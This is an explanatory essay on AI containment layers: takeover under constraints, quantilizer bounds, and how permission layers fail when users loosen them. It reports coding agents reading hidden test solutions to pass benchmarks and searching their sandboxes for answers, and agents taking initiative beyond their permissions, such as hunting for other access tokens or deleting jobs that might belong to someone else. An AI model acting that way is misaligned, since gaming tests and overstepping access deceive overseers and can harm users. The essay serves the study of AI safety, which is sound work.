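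In titotal's argument, taking over the world requires some level of ability *X*, and doing it under a set of constraints requires a higher level *Y*. Less capable systems are easier to build, so the first to reach *X* will probably fall well short of *Y*. One of titotal's examples is a system told to make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any deaths. A plan to hide for decades and build up strength would miss the deadline, and a plan to overpower everybody would almost certainly kill someone. Somebody may still think of a loophole, but titotal asks whether the last loophole is much harder to carry out than the first.

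This is a good reply to the claim that partial rules are worthless, though it is more convincing for some of the constraints than for others. A layer can enforce a budget from outside by refusing payments, and a deadline by cutting the power. The ban on causing deaths depends on predicting consequences, and titotal places it inside the system's goal, where it works only if training gave the system that goal. titotal accepts that ensuring this is a separate problem.

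Commenters also objected that constraints written by the same people share the same blind spots, so adding a second does little to stop a system that has found a way past the first. titotal answered that some constraints leave almost no way round them, since nobody could conquer medieval France in one second. Another objection was that an assistant limited to a minute's work or to small goals can't do long-term planning, which is much of what people would want a very capable system for. titotal replied that even a loose limit, such as a hundred years or a trillion paperclips, greatly reduces what a system could gain from a takeover. Such limits help with systems that want an unlimited amount of something, but do little to prevent smaller failures, such as an assistant cancelling an insurance policy.

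### How hard the system has to search

Two simple bounds show when a flawed measure is safe to optimise. Let *V* be the true value of a plan and *S* the score the system gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than *ε* on any plan the system can reach. If *m* is the plan with the highest score and *v* is the best plan in truth, then

*V*(*m*) ≥ *S*(*m*) − *ε* ≥ *S*(*v*) − *ε* ≥ *V*(*v*) − 2*ε*.

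The middle step holds because *m* has the highest score. So *m* is at most 2*ε* worse than the best option, however hard the system searches. If the assistant's estimates are never wrong by more than £50, its choice is never more than £100 worse than the best one.

The condition applies to every reachable plan, so a small average error is not enough. If one plan in a million has a true cost of £20,000 that the score omits, a thorough search may well pick that plan because of the omission. A containment layer can help by making such plans unreachable. It then needs to block only the plans on which the score is badly wrong, rather than all harm. The guarantee compares the system's choice with the best plan the layer allows, so a strict layer may still rule out a much better plan.

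The other bound limits the search instead of the error. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a "quantilizer", a system that ranks plans by score and then picks at random from the best fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour, rather than the single best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced this work, gives an example of the problem quantilizers address. A system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its instructions don't mention crashes.

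A quantilizer discards at most a share 1 − *q* of ordinary behaviour, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

P(harm) ≤ P₀(harm) / *q*,

where P₀ is the probability under ordinary behaviour. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the plans an assistant might ordinarily produce is harmful, gets past the layer and scores higher than every harmless plan. The chance of ending up with a harmful plan then depends on how the system chooses:

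| How the system chooses | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 random plans | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% |
| Best of 10,000 | More than 99.9% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | At most 1% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | At most 10% |

The figure for the best of 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. The rules and the gap are the same in the first row and the fifth, and only the amount of searching differs. The result also depends on harmful plans scoring well. If harm were unrelated to the score, the best of 10,000 plans would be harmful 0.1% of the time, the same as a random plan.

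If better rules close nine-tenths of the gap, so that only 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful and unblocked, the best of 1,000 plans is harmful 9.5% of the time instead of 63%. But for a system that considers 10,000 plans, the figure is 63% again. Improving an incomplete layer is therefore worthwhile against a given system, but the layer may need further improvement as systems improve. These numbers probably understate how quickly a real system would find a gap, because real systems don't draw plans at random, and a trained agent may go straight to the kind of plan that has worked before.

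*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the method helps. If the hidden cost of ordinary behaviour averages *k*, the hidden cost of a quantilizer's behaviour averages at most *k*/*q*. No other method offers a better guarantee when plans may be far worse than they look but not much better. When hidden costs have a known limit, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has the better guarantee.

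Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using recordings of people playing. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers by the true measure in all three games. However, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game did substantially better than imitating the human players, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

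The method also requires someone to supply a sample of ordinary behaviour that is itself reasonably safe, and the sample will hardly ever include a plan that no person would think of. The bound applies to each choice separately, so it weakens over a series of choices. If a system makes ten choices in a row and picks from the best tenth of the options each time, some sequences can become ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. A gate also can't distinguish the first action the model generated from the best of a million. Limiting the search usually means changing the system inside the layer, which containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

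### What models do when they find a shortcut

Coding tests provide most of the direct evidence on how models treat gaps. A model gets a task and counts as successful if it passes a set of tests. The gap is any way of passing those tests without doing the task.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted such a gap in 89 programming tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder that the agent had no business opening, and recorded automatically whether it did. Five agents attempted the tasks under instructions that ranged from no warning to a ban on reading that folder. The share of runs in which three of the agents used the folder, where the published figures allow a comparison, was:

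| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | Lower than with the general warning |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers rarely know in advance which gap an agent will find. The warning reduced the problem for most agents but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the folder more often with the warning than without it. The explicit ban worked much better, but writing it required already knowing about the gap. Even then, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that a ban on reading the files might not cover running them. All these instructions depended on the model complying, whereas a file permission that denied access to the folder would have stopped every agent.

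The rates also depend heavily on the kind of gap. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. In one, the tests contradicted the task, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the models did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. In the other, they cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three models but cheated least when the tests contradicted the task, so a single number can't describe a model's tendency to exploit gaps.

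Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested how models behave when there is no gap to find, using 20 difficult problems from large open-source projects. Gui removed every trace of the later fixes from the files and cut off the network. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, often after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched increasingly obscure parts of the machine, and some did so after recognising that they were in a test. The sandbox held, so none of these attempts produced an answer.

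Both studies found more of this behaviour on harder tasks, which fits the argument's third premise. A shortcut has little advantage when honest work is easy. Gui thinks models learned the habit in training environments where the answers had leaked, and doesn't see it as a sign of intelligence. If so, training without leaked answers would reduce it. Gui also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary work.

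### Models that are not looking for gaps

All of this assumes that the system's measure of success differs from what people want. A model that shared its user's aims would have no reason to cancel the insurance, so the gap in the rules would go unused. Most people don't test the limits of the law in daily life, and a well-disposed model might treat its rules the same way. This is probably the main reason agents with wide permissions do useful work most of the time.

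An agent with good intentions can still do harm where the rules have a gap. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instructions, and goals of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see agents acting on goals of their own in practice, but it had records of agents taking too much initiative. In one incident, an agent that met a login error partway through a task began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

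Each agent came across a gap in its rules while trying to finish a task, not by searching for one. In such accidents, the chance of harm depends on how often the agent encounters the gap in ordinary work, so closing the gaps it encounters most often removes most of the risk. The same rules may be much less effective against a system that searches for gaps.

Containment is meant to limit a model's effects whatever its disposition, so relying on a good disposition also gives up part of that purpose. The layer would matter less if developers could verify that a model was well disposed. Since they can't, a layer with gaps is safest around a model that probably isn't disposed to use them.

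### When people loosen a strict layer

A layer can also fail because it blocks too much. People who have work to do will then widen the rules, approve requests without reading them or switch the layer off. The layer can fail this way even if its rules had no gaps to begin with and the AI system never searched for any.

Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the figure had reached 97% by August. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. But paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were given, which shows that people do stop reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when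 there is more to decide.

Users also loosened the rules. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

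Each of those rules changes the specification. Whoever wrote the original list of permitted commands may have considered every entry, but adding one line that allows Python permits almost anything. Users usually add that line to avoid being interrupted, without carefully weighing the risk.

A layer that misses more can therefore be safer in use. Suppose a strict layer misses only 1% of dangerous actions, but people switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, the share that gets through is

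0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 26%.

Anthropic's judge missed 17% of real cases of overreach. Suppose a looser layer missed the same share, but everybody left it on. With these numbers, it would let through less than the strict layer unless people switched the strict layer off in fewer than about 16% of sessions.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those guarded by the judge. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each, and because another model graded the sessions.

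The company has also tried to stop users from undoing the rules by accident. When the judge is on, the product ignores users' broadest permissions, such as the one for Python. The judge is also never supposed to approve a short list of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to turn the judge off or run the command personally. Because the list is short, users seldom run into it, and they have to act deliberately to get round it.
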